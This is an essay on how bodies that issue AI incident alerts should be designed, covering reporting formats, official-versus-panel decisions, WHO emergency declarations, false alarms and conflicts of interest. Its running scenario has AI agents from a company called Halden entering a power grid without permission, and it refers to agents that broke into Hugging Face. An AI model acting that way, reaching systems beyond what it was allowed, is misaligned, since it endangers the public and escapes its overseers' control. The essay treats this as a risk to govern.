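The problem is much worse between rival countries. Wilkinson and colleagues think that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to its companies' models and training methods, and that the United States doesn't want an international agreement to constrain its industry. That rules out MAGIC for now. A narrow channel for accidents requires far less from both governments, which is probably why they could agree on one at all. But Triolo told VOA that whether it lasts will depend on how well each side protects the other's sensitive information.

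### One more address to write to

Depending on the incident, Halden may already have to report to the EU, California and, from January, New York. A dedicated body would require one more report, so an engineer trying to stop the agents would have to spend another hour on forms.

A shared form would remove most of that burden. Mehta suggests that each country or bloc keep its own coordinator, such as the AI Office in Europe and the AI Security Institute in Britain, but that they all use the same format and recognise each other's procedures. Halden could then write one report and send it to every coordinator. Banking regulation works similarly, with each country applying common standards on its own.

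It is also useful to keep other reporting routes open, because if one office received every warning, a single careless official could lose the one that mattered. O'Brien and colleagues intend their coordinator as a minimum and would let companies, agencies and whistleblowers keep talking to each other directly. Several bodies can receive reports with little harm, provided that they share them, but it can cause confusion if more than one declares alerts, as Roojin Habibi feared when Africa CDC and the WHO both declared mpox an emergency. A new body should therefore be able to take reports from anyone, but governments would have to settle whether its alert or another body's takes precedence.

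### A body that can't give orders

Apart from MAGIC, these bodies would mostly have to persuade others to act. The coordinator can send Halden's report to CISA but can't make CISA act on it. The IAEA passes on a warning and leaves each country to decide whether to hand out iodine tablets. Wilkinson and colleagues partly blame the failed international response to COVID-19 on the WHO's lack of enforcement powers, but they put as much weight on governments that blamed each other and hoarded vaccines. Those governments would probably not have obeyed a stronger WHO.

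A weak alert body has one advantage, which is that people are more willing to confide in it because it can't punish them. NASA's aviation reporting system works on that basis. But many of its alert messages concern small faults that nobody has a reason to leave unfixed, whereas Halden might have a strong commercial reason to dispute an alert.

Mehta's working groups offer a way around this, because they would agree on their first steps before anything went wrong. The regulator might promise, for instance, to cut an agent off from outside networks within an hour if the coordinator confirmed that it had entered a power grid without permission. On Monday evening, the coordinator would then only need to confirm that the agents were inside the grid, and wouldn't need the power to order the cutoff. If the agents were still there an hour later, the regulator would have to explain why.

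## Is one official or a panel faster and less often wrong?

The coordinator's confirmation could come from one duty officer or from a committee, and the choice matters a lot in the following example, which uses invented numbers. A competent judge who reads a report recognises a real danger 70% of the time and wrongly sees danger in 20% of harmless cases. Nine such judges read the same report and decide independently.

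The panel's error rates depend on how many of its nine members have to say yes. If one yes is enough, the panel misses a real danger only when all nine members miss it, which has a 0.3^9 chance, or about 2 in 100,000. But it avoids a false alarm only when all nine see that a case is harmless. The chance of that is 0.8^9, or 13%, so the panel raises a false alarm in 87% of harmless cases.

For a rule that needs at least k yes votes, the chance of an alert is the sum of the chances of getting exactly k votes, k + 1 votes and so on up to nine:

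P(alert) = Σ C(9, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(9 − j), for j from k to 9

Here p is 0.7 for a real danger and 0.2 for a harmless case, and C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j judges out of nine. The table shows the results for 10,000 reports, of which 100 (1%) describe a real danger.

| Rule | Real dangers caught | Harmless cases that lead to an alert | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
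|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 70% | 20% | 70 | 1,980 | 3.4% |
| Any one of nine | Nearly 100% | 87% | 100 | 8,571 | 1.2% |
| Three of nine | 99.6% | 26% | 100 | 2,592 | 3.7% |
| Five of nine (a majority) | 90% | 2% | 90 | 194 | 32% |
| Six of nine | 73% | 0.3% | 73 | 30 | 71% |
| All nine | 4% | Almost 0% | 4 | 0 | Almost 100% |

A majority vote catches more dangers than one judge and raises a tenth as many false alarms. Two in three of its alerts are still false, because harmless reports outnumber real dangers by 99 to 1. The voting rule matters at least as much as the number of judges. If any one of nine judges can issue an alert, the panel raises over four times as many false alarms as a single judge, but it misses almost every danger if all nine must agree.

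A low threshold therefore suits only steps that impose little burden. Under the EU's rules, for example, a third of the scientific panel can ask for a developer's records, but an alert needs a majority.

The rules also differ in speed. If one yes is enough, the alert goes out as soon as the quickest judge sees the danger, but if a majority is required, it has to wait for the fifth yes, which may come from someone asleep in another time zone.

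### Nine judges reading the same file

The table assumes that the judges err independently, but people who rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that in one harmless case in ten, the file contains an error that would fool anyone, such as a customer's own actions logged as those of Halden's agents. If each judge also errs in a ninth of the other harmless cases, each still has a false-alarm rate of 20%. But the majority's rate rises from 2% to about 10%, almost entirely because of the faulty files.

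Missing evidence can similarly make a panel worse at catching real dangers. Suppose the decisive evidence is missing in a fifth of them, so nobody can recognise the danger. A judge who catches 87.5% of the rest still catches 70% overall, but the majority now catches 80% instead of 90%. With both changes, only about 7% of the majority's alerts are true, down from 32%. Adding judges wouldn't help, because they would be reading the same file.

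The EU's panel is vulnerable to this, since most members may have to vote on a colleague's summary of a developer's records. The panel could reduce the problem by having a second member summarize the records separately. It could also have members write down their opinions before hearing each other's.

A majority vote also works badly when most of the panel don't understand the danger. If each of nine judges has only a 40% chance of recognising an AI-designed virus, a majority recognises it 27% of the time. One judge picked at random would do better, and a biosecurity specialist would probably do better still.

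### How sure should a declarer be?

A declarer almost never knows for certain that a danger is real. Let p be the probability that it is, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of a missed alarm. Issuing the alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the alert is a mistake only if the danger isn't real. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. The alert is the better choice when

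(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

In the Halden case, suppose that a false alarm costs $1 million, mostly in overtime for grid operators, and that a timely alert would prevent $49 million in damage. The alert is worth issuing if the danger is more than 2% likely (1/50). According to the table, the danger is 3.4% likely when a single judge says yes, so the duty officer should issue the alert without waiting for colleagues.

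M includes only the damage an alert would prevent. If operators are slow to change their passwords and the alert prevents only half of the $49 million, the threshold rises to 3.9%, so the duty officer needs more evidence.

If cutting off Halden's agents by mistake costs customers $20 million, and doing it in time prevents the full $49 million, a cutoff is justified only when the danger is more than 29% likely (20/69). The danger is 32% likely when a majority of nine independent judges says yes, which is just enough, but only 7% likely when the majority was misled by the same file. On these figures, one person should be able to issue the alert and a panel should approve the cutoff, provided that the panel has its own sources and can meet quickly.

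The formula also implies that an official who is 40% sure should stay silent only if a false alarm would do more than two-thirds as much harm as a missed one. Nobody knows these harms precisely, and people who agree on the probability may still disagree about whether to issue an alert because they estimate the harms differently.

### Where the time went in four outbreaks

WHO's emergency declarations are the best available record of how an official and a committee work together under pressure. The dates for four outbreaks show roughly who or what delayed the alert.

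| Outbreak | WHO learns of it | Emergency Committee first meets | PHEIC declared | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 13 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 (148 days) | The Director-General did not convene the committee |
| Ebola, DRC | 1 August 2018 | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019 (350 days) | The committee advised against an alert three times |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 (30 days) | Missing information, then a divided committee |
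| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 (12 days) | Missing information |

On 24 January 2014, early in the Ebola epidemic, the head of a health post in Meliandou, a village in Guinea, told district officials about five cases of severe and rapidly fatal diarrhoea. According to *Understanding Ebola*, local investigators mistook the disease for cholera, and bacteria in the patients' samples seemed to confirm this. Guinea's health ministry issued an alert on 13 March, and WHO's regional office opened an investigation the same day. Accounts differ on when a French laboratory identified Ebola. *Understanding Ebola* gives 14 March, while *Learning from Ebola Virus* says the result came eight days after the ministry asked for help.

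On 23 March WHO announced the outbreak, with 49 cases and 29 deaths. Liberia reported its first cases a week later, according to *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015*, so WHO knew by the end of March that a deadly disease had crossed a border. The committee didn't meet until August, and it then took only two days to recommend a declaration, which means nearly all of the delay after March came before anyone consulted it.

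Explanations for that delay differ. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* argues that the legal criteria were met in March and that WHO hesitated partly because critics had accused it of overreacting to influenza in 2009. *Learning from Ebola Virus* likewise notes that critics had called Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, alarmist.

Honigsbaum's *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (2017) gives a different account, based on internal WHO documents and interviews. He argues that by 2014 experts saw Ebola more as a neglected tropical disease than as a potential global threat, so WHO's system for sorting outbreaks gave it low priority. If he is right, a panel might have been just as slow, because its members would probably have shared that view. But a committee able to call its own meeting might have saved months if the delay came from fear of another embarrassment.

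In 2018–19 the committee itself held up the declaration of an emergency. The DRC declared the outbreak on 1 August 2018, and Tedros convened the committee 11 weeks later. It advised against declaring an emergency in October, April and June. When the disease reached Uganda in June, the committee called the new cases "not unexpected", as quoted in Medical Brief. The same article argues that the outbreak had met the criteria by the April meeting, because the regulations require only a high potential for international spread. If so, the committee's advice delayed the declaration by at least three months. By the time the committee supported a declaration in July, there had been 2,501 cases and 1,668 deaths.

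Tedros is also partly responsible for this delay, since he could have overruled the committee, as he did over mpox in 2022. An official who nearly always follows a committee benefits from its expertise but also repeats its mistakes.

In the first three weeks of COVID-19, the main problem was a lack of information, because Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. Tedros convened the committee two days later. *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020), written by a committee member, reports that the 15 members split almost evenly on 22 and 23 January. Tedros said that the outbreak was an emergency in China but not yet a global one. He then travelled to Beijing, and on 30 January the committee met again and recommended a declaration. By then, 18 countries outside China had reported 98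 cases, according to WHO.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. If so, the decision came eight days after there was enough evidence for it. The panel also asked why Tedros had not convened the committee earlier, according to The Quint's *WHO, China ‘Could Have Acted More Quickly’*. But an official acting in mid-January would have had to overrule or ignore China's account of the virus's spread, however obvious that spread looks in hindsight.

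### Two days saved in May 2026

The Ebola declaration of May 2026 is the only one of the four that the official made before the committee met. WHO (2026) reported that the committee met two days later, on 19 May, and agreed with the declaration. If Tedros had waited, he would probably have issued the same alert two days later. A willing Director-General can usually get advice about that quickly. According to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, the first Emergency Committee, in 2009, met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it.

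Much more time had passed before the evidence reached either of them. Akem and Oben reconstructed the timeline from public documents in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (2026). The earliest known patient fell ill on 24 April. Reports of unexplained deaths appeared on social media on 5 May, the province sent an official notification on 8 May, and a laboratory in Kinshasa detected the virus on 14 May. The DRC declared the outbreak on 15 May, and Tedros declared the PHEIC on 17 May.

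Testing caused part of the delay. The laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, could test only for the Zaire strain of Ebola, which had caused most of the country's previous outbreaks. The results were negative, so the laboratory set the samples aside instead of sending them on, the head of the national laboratory told Bonnerot, Kasongo and colleagues (2026), in *Flawed tests and funerals allowed Ebola to spread undetected, sources say*. WHO later concluded that the outbreak had begun in February, according to ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). Skipping the committee saved two days, compared with the about three months in which the disease spread undetected.

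Tedros's haste led to one error. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) at first listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, which WHO corrected the same day after a second test came back negative. The declaration didn't depend on that case. WHO admitted "significant uncertainties" about the number of infections, but 8 of the first 13 samples were positive and the virus had already reached Uganda. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that the DRC had had 400 to 800 cases by the day of the declaration, while laboratories had confirmed eight.

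These four cases don't support a simple claim that one official is faster than a panel. In 2014 the official was slow and the committee was quick once asked for advice, while in 2018–19 the committee held back an official who could have acted without it. A committee's advice adds about two days if the committee meets promptly and agrees. It can add months if only the official can call a meeting, or if the official won't act without the committee's approval. Changing the rules on those two points would save more time than choosing between an official and a panel.

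### Do committees apply the criteria consistently?

A fast alert is less useful if the same evidence would have produced a different answer a year earlier. In *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) checked how consistent the committees were. They read 66 statements that WHO had published on the committees' behalf about nine events, and noted which parts of the legal definition of a public health emergency of international concern each committee had used.

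The committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely and applied them inconsistently, and many of their statements did not explain which criteria the event had met. In the 2018–19 Ebola outbreak, for example, the committee's chair said in April 2019 that a declaration would bring no added benefit. Added benefit isn't part of the definition, though the chair's judgement about the consequences of an alert may have been sensible.

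Published statements are an imperfect guide to what happened in the meetings. A committee may explain good reasoning badly, or give reasons other than the ones it acted on. Pielke, in *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice*, says it is unclear whether the committee holds formal votes. That makes it hard to treat the WHO record as a test of voting panels like the nine judges in the table, who know how many of them have to agree.

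Three of the nine events that Mullen and colleagues studied were never declared a PHEIC. One was Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease related to SARS. A committee met about it ten times between 2013 and 2015 and never recommended a declaration. MERS caused serious outbreaks in Saudi Arabia and South Korea but no pandemic. Another was a 2018 Ebola outbreak in the west of the DRC, which ended within about three months. The committees seem to have been right to hold back in these cases. Critics who count only the late declarations overlook the false alarms that a cautious committee may have prevented.

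No comparable study has examined how consistently a Director-General would decide alone, so the committees' inconsistency is not evidence that one official would be more consistent. It is a reason to give the committees clearer criteria.

Written questions don't remove the problem either. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012), Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues studied the chart that governments use to decide whether to notify WHO. They concluded that more prescriptive criteria, and training for the people who apply them, could improve the results.

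### The 1976 swine flu programme

An official and a panel both backed the best-known false alarm in American public health. In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a type of influenza that normally infects pigs. Laboratories confirmed 13 cases, and blood tests suggested that up to 230 soldiers had caught the virus. Scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 675,000 Americans.

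On 24 March President Gerald Ford met a group of experts that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands on whether to vaccinate the whole population, and the experts supported doing so. He then offered to hear any doubts in private, but nobody came forward. He announced the programme that day.

More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government suspended the programme. The virus had not spread beyond the base. Doctors had linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, with about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

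The show of hands gave Ford much less assurance than the table suggests, because the experts all knew about the same few cases and voted in front of each other and the president. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government, reported in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) that private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2% to 20%. A show of hands couldn't reveal that range, because an expert who thought the chance was 2% and one who thought it was 20% could both raise a hand.

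Even 2% may have been enough to justify making the vaccine, given what happened in 1918. It was much harder to justify giving it to 40 million healthy people after months without a new outbreak. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised the government for treating these as one decision. The threshold formula supports them, because a false alarm would do far less harm if the vaccine had only been manufactured than if it had also been injected. Ford's alert turned out to be false, but his bigger mistake was to commit in March to a response he could have decided on in the autumn.

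### Do people ignore warnings after false alarms?

In the formula, the harm from a false alarm should include the harm done when people ignore later warnings because of it. Some of the best evidence on this comes from tornado warnings, because American forecasters issue thousands of them and can check afterwards whether a tornado came.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when that share was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical difference between an area and the average). The effect was about as large as that of differences in warning time. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by detecting more tornadoes if doing so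 also caused more false alarms.

Forecasters have since raised the threshold for issuing a warning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. They now miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that the change had merit because it reduces false alarms.

Other research gives forecasters less reason to worry about false alarms. In surveys in the south-eastern United States, people in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say that they took shelter. Trainor (2015) found that people also differ over what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado misses their street but hits the next town, one resident may think the warning was right while a neighbour may think that sheltering was a waste of time.

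Simmons and Sutter's study has the advantage of measuring deaths, which are more direct evidence than survey answers. But areas with many false alarms may also have weaker houses or more tornadoes at night, and a statistical analysis can only partly correct for these differences. People answering the surveys may remember taking shelter more often than they did. It is reasonable to treat lost trust as a real harm, but nobody knows how large it is.

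The effect of false alarms may be larger for AI alerts that go to professionals. A family can shelter from a tornado in a few minutes, whereas a grid operator that changes every password may have to delay maintenance and bring in extra staff. If the operator does this for four false alerts, its managers may well tell staff to wait for confirmation before acting on a fifth. A short explanation of why an alert was wrong, such as that the agents' access turned out to be legitimate, might prevent some of this.

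### Fear of blame after L'Aquila

Whoever decides on alerts also has to consider what will happen to them after a mistake. In early 2009 hundreds of small tremors shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, claimed he could predict earthquakes by measuring radon gas, and the authorities reported him for causing alarm. On 31 March six scientists and Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, met in the city to assess the risk.

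In a television interview before the meeting, De Bernardinis said scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, reasoning that seismologists don't accept. He agreed with the interviewer that people should relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives said some of them had stayed indoors because of the reassurance.

In October 2012 a court convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. The judge faulted them for assessing the risk superficially and reassuring the public, though many newspapers reported that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which he did not have to serve. Italy's highest court upheld that outcome in 2015.

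The head of the national commission that advises on major risks resigned after the first verdict, and several colleagues left with him. Three months later, in January 2013, the authorities warned people in Garfagnana, in Tuscany, that another earthquake might follow a recent one. Thousands spent the night outdoors, but no earthquake came. Some Italians blamed the L'Aquila verdict for the warning. One case can't prove that the verdict was the cause, and tremors can justify caution even if nothing follows. But experts who have just seen colleagues convicted over a reassurance have an obvious reason to prefer a false alarm.

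Blame can also discourage experts from raising an alarm. Giuliani got into trouble for sounding one, and Margaret Chan had faced accusations of alarmism before the 2014 Ebola epidemic. A single official is more exposed to both pressures than a panel member, because everyone knows who decided. Supporters of a single official want that exposure because it encourages care, but it may also encourage officials to choose the mistake that will cause them the least trouble. Being on a panel didn't protect the scientists at L'Aquila, though, since the first court convicted all of them over the risk assessment they had made as a group.

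A law could reduce the problem by judging those who decide on alerts by the evidence they had and the reasons they recorded at the time. An official who recorded a 5% risk and issued an alert would not be penalized if the danger turned out not to be real, provided that the evidence supported the estimate and the harms at stake justified the alert. Someone who gave reassurance without looking at the evidence would still be held accountable.

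### What would settle the question

The WHO record is too small to settle the question. Directors-General have declared only about ten emergencies since 2009, nearly always on a committee's advice, so there is almost no evidence of how a Director-General or a committee would decide alone. Researchers would need about 60 real dangers under each arrangement to reliably tell one that catches 70% of them from one that catches 90%.

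Hindsight also makes these decisions hard to judge. Critics who say an outbreak had met the criteria by March or April know it later killed thousands of people, but at the time it may have looked much like other outbreaks that died out. An alert can also change the outcome. If operators change their passwords after a warning and the power stays on, it may be impossible to tell whether the warning worked or was a false alarm.

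WHO could start by keeping better records. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* proposes that WHO re-examine the criteria for a PHEIC after every major emergency to improve their predictive accuracy. WHO would learn more if it also reviewed events that never became emergencies, and if the Director-General and each committee member wrote down a probability before discussing a case.

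Researchers could then grade the estimates with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the danger was real and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better. An official who gave a real danger a 40% probability would score 0.36, and a committee whose average was 80% would score 0.04. Scores from many cases would show whose estimates are more accurate, and whether averaging nine estimates helps as much as expected from the arithmetic.

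AI regulators could get an answer sooner by running drills. They could give files on 60 real dangers and several hundred harmless glitches to duty officers working alone and to panels meeting by video call at night. They would have to limit each file to what was known in the first hours and leave out famous cases, such as the Hugging Face break-in, because participants would recognise them. The regulators would record how long each decision took, how many dangers the officers and panels each caught, and how many false alarms they each raised. Both would probably do better in drills than in real emergencies, because a drill can't reproduce the fear of a trial or an angry president.

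## How should conflicts of interest be handled?

A drill can't reproduce the effect of money either. The duty officer in a drill doesn't own shares in the company whose product looks dangerous, and isn't hoping for a job there. In Halden's case, the company's own engineers would be best placed to judge whether the agents could cut the power. Recent former employees, paid outside testers, and engineers at competitors such as Tarn might also know. All of these people might gain or lose from an alert. If the regulator excluded all of them, it might have to rely on academics who know the product only as customers.

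Someone with a conflict of interest may still give an honest and correct answer, but nobody else can tell whether they have, and people are poor judges of their own bias. Suspicion alone can do harm. For example, a grid operator who thinks Tarn is behind an alert about Halden may not change the passwords.

WHO faced the same difficulty in 2009, when many leading experts on influenza had ties to the companies that made influenza drugs and vaccines.

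### The secret committee of 2009

A new influenza virus, H1N1, appeared in North America in the spring of 2009. Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, convened an Emergency Committee on 25 April and declared a PHEIC on its advice. WHO also had a separate six-phase scale for influenza, and on 11 June Chan moved to phase 6, meaning a pandemic had begun. Vaccine makers had invested about $4 billion in a vaccine against the virus, and they had contracts with governments that would take effect once WHO declared a pandemic.

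WHO named only the committee's chair, John Mackenzie, and said that secrecy protected the other members from outside influence. They declared their interests to WHO and worked without pay. For more than a year, the public could not check whether the people advising Chan had ties to the companies that stood to profit.

The 2009 flu pandemic turned out milder than many experts had feared, and governments began trying to get out of their vaccine contracts. In June 2010 the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published an investigation, *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010). Its most damaging findings were about WHO's 2004 guidelines, which told countries that were considering antiviral drugs to stockpile them in advance. Fred Hayden wrote the section on antivirals while Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures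 and consultancy. Two other experts who wrote parts of the guidelines, Arnold Monto and Karl Nicholson, had also received money from drug companies.

None of the three had hidden these ties. Monto and Nicholson had declared theirs in medical journals, and Hayden told the journalists that participants had filled in WHO's declaration forms. But WHO did not publish the ties alongside the guidelines, and Chan's office refused to release the forms. WHO's 2003 rules recommended that people with a conflict of interest not take part in the work it affected.

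Cohen and Carter also identified three members of the secret committee. One was Monto, who had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from the vaccine maker GlaxoSmithKline in 2009. The other two, Masato Tashiro and John Wood, had no personal financial ties to the industry, although Wood's institute worked closely with it.

Critics were also suspicious of a change in wording. For years WHO documents had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", but WHO removed the phrase in May 2009, a month before it declared a pandemic.

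Later in June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national parliamentarians, passed a resolution on the affair, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (PACE, 2010). The Assembly said that the lack of transparency had raised concerns about the industry's influence, and regretted that WHO would not publish the committee members' names and interests. It wanted all experts' declarations of interest made public "without exception", and anyone with a conflict of interest excluded from sensitive decisions.

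In a letter quoted in *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (Mara, 2010), Chan denied that the industry had influenced her: "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making."

WHO published the names in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. According to KEI's *WHO releases names of experts and advisor to the Emergency Committee*, six of the 16 people on the list had declared interests:

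- Monto had consulted for five drug companies, for less than $10,000 each, and his research unit had received a grant from the vaccine maker Sanofi Pasteur.
- The research units or laboratories of Wood, Nancy Cox and Maria Zambon had received money from vaccine makers or their trade association.
- Neil Ferguson, an adviser to the committee, had consulted for drug companies until 2007.
- Claude Thibeault was a medical adviser to the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines.

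Thibeault's tie to the airline industry is easy to overlook because the scandal was about vaccines. Airlines lose money when an alert discourages travel, so his interest, if it had any effect, would have made a missed alarm more likely.

WHO judged that none of these ties justified excluding any member from all or part of the committee's work. It had told the members about each other's interests, so only people outside the committee had not known about them. The published list first named Roche and GlaxoSmithKline as Ferguson's former clients. WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* now also lists Novartis, a correction made after he supplied more information.

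### What the 2011 review found

WHO had asked outside experts to review its response. Their chair was Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the government's review of the 1976 swine flu programme. They read WHO's internal documents and heard from drug companies, the BMJ's editor and Paul Flynn, the British MP who had led the Council of Europe's inquiry.

*Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (WHO, 2011) found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decisions in the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. It noted that WHO had delayed declaring phase 6, the pandemic phase, until the virus was undeniably spreading in communities in several parts of the world. A company waiting for the declaration to start its contracts would have wanted it earlier. The report also considered alarm justified by the early data. Of 899 patients in Mexican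 hospitals, 58 had become critically ill, and 41% of those had died.

This is good evidence that nobody rigged the decision. It is weaker evidence that the experts were unbiased, because someone who has spent years working with vaccine makers may come to overrate vaccines without leaving any written record of it. The delay is still evidence against the idea that bias hurried the declaration.

The reviewers had their own links to the people they were judging. Cohen and Carter noted that 13 of the 29 were on the roster from which WHO chooses its emergency committees. Mackenzie and Anthony Evans, both members of the Emergency Committee, sat on the review until they resigned from it. In its favour, the group took testimony in public and published its draft conclusions for comment.

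The reviewers did criticise WHO for dealing with conflicts too slowly and for keeping the names secret, which had fed the suspicion that it had something to hide. Secrecy also harmed people who had nothing to do with the decision. David Salisbury, who chaired WHO's vaccine advisory group, told the BMJ that journalists had abused the group's members, whose names were public, over advice they never gave.

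WHO's reviewers made four recommendations about conflicts:

1. WHO should publish members' names, backgrounds and relevant ties when it proposes to appoint them.
2. New members should start with a probationary period, during which the public can comment on them.
3. WHO should write down which conflicts disqualify someone, and when it may make an exception to get expertise it needs.
4. WHO should appoint an ethics officer.

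The probationary period lets members start work while outsiders check their declarations. This is useful because an emergency committee may have to meet within two days and can't wait for a public consultation.

In 2011 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, urged governments to support all the review's recommendations, as WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response* records. WHO has since published the names of emergency committee members while the committees are still working. At meetings on COVID-19, an ethics official reminded members to disclose their interests before the discussion began. These practices are a large improvement on 2009, but WHO still judges whether a tie is serious.

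### Five remedies and what they cost

Organisations have five main ways to deal with conflicts of interest. Each gives up a different amount of expertise.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: members publish their ties | Hidden ties, and scandals when they come out | Little expertise, but any bias remains |
| Recusal: a member leaves a particular case | People deciding cases in which they have a stake | The member's knowledge, in the case where it may be greatest |
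| Exclusion: people with certain ties can't join | Paid loyalty to a company | Most of those who know the newest models |
| Cooling-off period: people wait for some years after a tie ends | Lingering loyalty, and quick moves between company and panel | The most up-to-date knowledge |
| Balanced membership: people with ties sit beside people without | One interest dominating the vote | Little expertise, but some votes may be biased |

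The length of a cooling-off period matters. Ferguson's consultancies ended in 2007, so a one-year rule would have let him advise on the 2009 pandemic, but a three-year rule would have excluded him. Three years is a very long time in AI, and a researcher who left an AI company in 2023 has probably never worked there with agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

Barbara Mintzes, a specialist in drug policy, suggested a sixth option to the BMJ, in which experts with industry ties could advise a committee but not sit on it. In Halden's case, the company's engineers would explain to the panel how the agents got in, answer its questions and leave before the vote. The panel would still get most of their knowledge, but it would need members who understand the subject well enough to notice when a witness leaves something out.

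Nicholson told the BMJ that companies and experts with conflicts of interest should not be excluded altogether, because they hold some of the most relevant information and decision-makers could lose access to it. His own ties to industry give him a reason to think so, but he is right that such companies and experts hold this information.

### Does disclosure work?

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the most common one. The evidence for it is mixed.

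*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of a jar of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had studied the jar closely gave each person a suggestion. Advisers paid more for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid more for high estimates suggested about $20 if their conflict of interest was secret, and about $24 if they had to disclose it. Estimators discounted the advice when the conflict was disclosed, but not by enough to offset the higher suggestions, so their estimates were slightly higher than when the conflict was secret.

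Advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest may feel free to exaggerate, or may exaggerate to make up for the distrust they expect. The effect on real alerts could be smaller, because a scientist on a public panel has a reputation to protect and the advisers in the experiment did not.

Disclosure can also discourage people from taking on conflicts in the first place. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest and found that they tended to avoid it if they would have to disclose it. This suggests that a panel should tell people what they will have to publish well before it recruits them, while they can still turn down a contract that would create a conflict.

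Readers don't respond to disclosure consistently. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and the doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had funded its trial, even when the trial was rigorous. In a trial at a medical journal, John and colleagues (2019) found that telling reviewers about authors' conflicts didn't change how they rated the papers. Grid operators who read a list of panel members' ties might therefore ignore it or reject a sound alert because of it.

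The closest evidence on how conflicts of interest might affect a vote on an AI alert comes from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs. Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings and found that at least one member had declared a conflict at 73% of them. Only 1% of members had stepped aside. Removing the votes of everyone with a conflict would not have changed the result of any meeting.

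Pham-Kanter (2014) examined the votes of nearly 1,400 FDA advisers over 15 years and found that the kind of tie matters. Advisers with no ties had a 52% chance of voting for the company whose drug was under review. The chance was 63% for those with ties only to that company and 84% for those who served only on that company's advisory boards. Advisers with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. The ties may not have caused the votes, since companies may hire experts who already like their products. Still, the figures suggest that a panel should worry more about an expert who depends on one developer than about one who tests models for all of them.

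Fineberg told Cohen and Carter that disclosure can be enough for a journal article, but not when experts give advice that shapes policy. The FDA votes partly support him. Experts with a publicly disclosed tie to a single company still tended to vote differently, but a few such votes don't change the outcome when the majority is large enough.

### The EU panel's rule on contracts

The EU uses both exclusion and disclosure to handle conflicts of interest on its scientific panel. Under Article 10 of the European Commission's regulation, during their two-year term members may not be employed by an AI provider, or "in a contractual relationship" with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". Members must also declare anything that could compromise their independence or reasonably seem to, including the interests of close relatives. The Commission must publish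 these declarations, and the AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

The wording about contracts can be read in two ways. The stricter reading bans every contract with a provider, because any contract could affect a member's independence. A professor who pays for a chatbot subscription would then break the rule. The looser reading bans only contracts that could affect the member's judgement, so someone has to decide which ones those are. A chatbot subscription is clearly harmless, a well-paid testing contract clearly isn't, and free computing time for a research project is somewhere in between. The European Commission (2025) left out the words "which could affect" in its call for applicants, but the regulation is the binding text.

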